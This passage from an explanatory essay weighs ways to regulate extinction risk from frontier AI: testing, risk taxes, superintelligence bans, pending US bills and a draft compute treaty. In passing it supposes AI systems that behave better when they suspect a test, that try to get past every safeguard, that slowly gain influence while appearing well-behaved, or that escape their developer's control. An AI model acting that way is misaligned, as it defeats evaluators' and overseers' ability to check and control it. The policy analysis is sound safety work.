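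AI offers neither kind of evidence. No AI has caused human extinction, and if one did, nobody would be left to record it. Nobody has a complete list of the steps that might lead to human extinction, and multiplying the failure probabilities of separate safeguards makes little sense if one intelligent system is trying to get past all of them.

Testing helps less than one might hope. If a system has a probability r of causing a disaster in each trial, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that r is below a limit L, a tester needs about 3/L trials without a disaster, or 30,000 trials for a limit of 1 in 10,000. A developer could easily run that many tests, but the results would apply to the real world only if the tests gave the AI a realistic chance to take over and the AI did not behave better because it suspected a test.

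So a regulator could not yet certify that a model meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. The limit would still have some use, because it sets how strong the developer's evidence must eventually be. A developer whose own head of alignment science puts the risk at over 10% has clearly not met it, however imprecise that estimate is.

### Taxing the risk

A corrective tax would charge a developer for the expected harm of its project before the harm happens. This avoids the main weakness of damages, because the company is certain to pay a smaller sum instead of facing a ruinous one that it might never have to pay. At $1 million a life, the tax on a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be $8 billion. A developer worth $2 trillion could pay the tax on risks of up to 1 in 4,000. At a 10% risk, the tax would be $800 trillion, which would amount to a ban.

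Shavell points out, however, that officials must estimate expected harm to set a corrective tax, whereas strict liability requires only a measurement of actual harm. If officials believed a project's risk was 1 in a million when it was really 1 in 10,000, they would charge $8 billion for an expected harm of $800 billion.

Governments could instead tax something they can measure, such as computing power. Faivre and Cen see practical advantages in taxing AI. Tax offices already exist, companies already know how to deal with them, and the revenue could pay for inspectors. Congress can also pass tax bills by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. But companies may move their computing to wherever the tax is lowest. They would also pay the same tax on a large weather model as on an equally large AI agent that designs its own successors.

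A tax protects third parties less than a requirement to get permission, because a developer that can afford the tax may go ahead even if others object. The money would also go to one country's treasury, although most of the people at risk live elsewhere. The tax is easier to defend as a way to fund a regulator, because it would not then need to match the danger exactly.

### Banning superintelligence

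Under a ban, officials don't have to estimate each project's risk, but they still have to define what the ban covers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026) argues that the bill would cover systems people already use.

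It is hard to decide what a ban should cover if it aims to stop a company before it builds superintelligence. A law that covers only the finished system may apply too late to help anyone, while one that covers every step on the way also forbids a great deal of harmless work. In November Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. California legislators proposed something similar on 7 December, when they introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans, as KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports. A narrow ban leaves existing products alone and targets the process that worries Hubinger most. Enforcing it would be hard, though, because AI already writes much of the leading companies' code, and the law would have to specify how much AI help to allow.

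### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, three detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress, along with the proposed ban. None is law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What the government could block | Who would test models |
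|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | dangerous models, though without binding federal safety standards | independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | the release of any advanced model that lacks approval | independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | the release of unacceptably dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond set bounds | government evaluators inside the companies |
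| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | superintelligence and its precursors | not the bill's main method |

MONITOR, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the clearest example of prior approval, because a model would stay unreleased if officials did nothing. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. A power to block dangerous models is still valuable without binding standards, but developers are less sure what they must prove, and officials have less to cite when they refuse.

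The SAFE AI Act covers more of the danger because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could also limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources that go into new models, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They consider delay the bill's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months, starting in autumn 2028 if the bill passed in spring 2027. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the emergency power applies when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger". A model that slowly gained influence while behaving well might not meet that test until it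 was too late.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Gould and Bostock modelled both Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait and a 60-day wait, and estimate that the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 126 days.

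The plan goes further than a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Although the casualty threshold is low, a 10% chance of extinction over ten years might not qualify as imminent, because nobody could show that the disaster was about to happen.

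The employees behind the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of 28 July also want government action, but they asked only for international tools to slow automated AI research, not for an immediate slowdown. Their request makes sense even to someone unsure whether a slowdown will be necessary, because governments could not organise one quickly without a way to check compliance.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence until it was safe, possibly for decades. Training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Existing AI could stay in use.

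These limits are far stricter than anything in the American bills except the ban. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the July version of the FRONTIER Act applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The treaty would forbid training runs above a hundredth of that threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and would have exceeded the treaty's limit.

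To enforce the limits, governments would track AI chips from the factory and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need roughly two to four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster of that size could not do much. But training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took about 8 × 10²⁵. The draft therefore also restricts some research, which would be much harder to check because research is harder to detect than a warehouse of chips.

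Scher and colleagues think their agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written. They acknowledge that the political will did not exist, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the world would forgo some of AI's benefits. Two governments would also have most of the control at first, so the agreement would protect people in other countries without giving them much say.

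### Whether large companies would write the rules

White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry influences its regulator so much that the rules serve the industry. Expensive rules can protect big companies from small ones. If compliance costs $50 million, a start-up with $100 million must spend half its money, but the cost is negligible for a company worth $2 trillion. A compulsory wait could also preserve the leader's advantage, because its rivals would have to wait too.

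Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July version of FRONTIER scaled its requirements to a developer's size. Few start-ups could afford the largest training runs in any case.

Capture can also make rules too weak, which would be worse for third parties. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's October draft put the company's business interests ahead of safety and would arguably have made dangerous releases even harder to stop. The draft would also have let laboratories pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies had good reason to please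 them even without being paid for a particular rating.

Sacks's charge is a good reason to be suspicious of rules that companies draft, but it does not explain why so many people outside the industry want stricter ones. In a September letter to the Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards (ARI, 2026). These groups don't stand to gain from keeping start-ups out of the market.

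### Developers abroad and regulators who know too little

American law cannot stop a Chinese company from training a model in China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government can ban the sale of unapproved foreign models in its territory, but that gives little protection against a superintelligence that escapes from a laboratory overseas. National rules can therefore delay the risk of extinction only for a limited time. They are still worthwhile if the leading developers are American and would otherwise create much of the danger, and if the government uses the delay to seek an agreement.

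A regulator could also lack the knowledge to judge what it approves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for testing before release is only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow. Governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries. A regulator that approved models it did not understand might make matters worse, because the public would trust its approval.

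Supporters of FRONTIER hope to solve this with private expertise. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, says in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so a competitive market of verifiers would work better than fixed rules. Competition would help if verifiers won business by finding problems, but could do harm if developers chose the verifiers that asked the fewest questions. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five laboratories to test.

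How much a regulator's lack of knowledge favours developers depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove that a project is dangerous, the project can go ahead when the regulator knows too little to do so. If the developer must prove that the project is safe, the developer needs the knowledge, and the regulator only has to recognise a bad argument. That is easier than making a good argument, but still difficult when the system is cleverer than the people examining it.

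### Resilience instead of restriction

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) offer a different approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this leads to superintelligence, because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

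Resilience means being able to withstand and recover from an attack or accident, whoever caused it. Hospitals can keep backups that an intruder cannot reach, software companies can repair flaws faster, and laboratories that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures protect against foreign developers, criminals and companies that lie to their regulators, and don't require anyone to estimate the probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that attempts to restrict AI to a few trusted organisations could make society more fragile by concentrating power and creating single points of failure.

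Their case is persuasive for disasters that people can survive. It is weaker for extinction, because nobody would be left to recover, although resilience might still prevent extinction by denying a hostile AI the means to cause it. How much this weakness matters depends on whether superintelligence is possible soon. If it is not, strict approval would lead to deaths by delaying medicines and would achieve little. If it is, better backups and faster repairs might not be enough against an AI that can find flaws faster than people can fix them.

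Resilience also shifts much of the cost of safety onto third parties. A hospital that buys better backups is paying to protect itself from a danger someone else created, an arrangement California objects to in its lawsuit against OpenAI. A government could tax AI developers to pay for the hospital's backups, and it could start before Congress agreed on which models to block.
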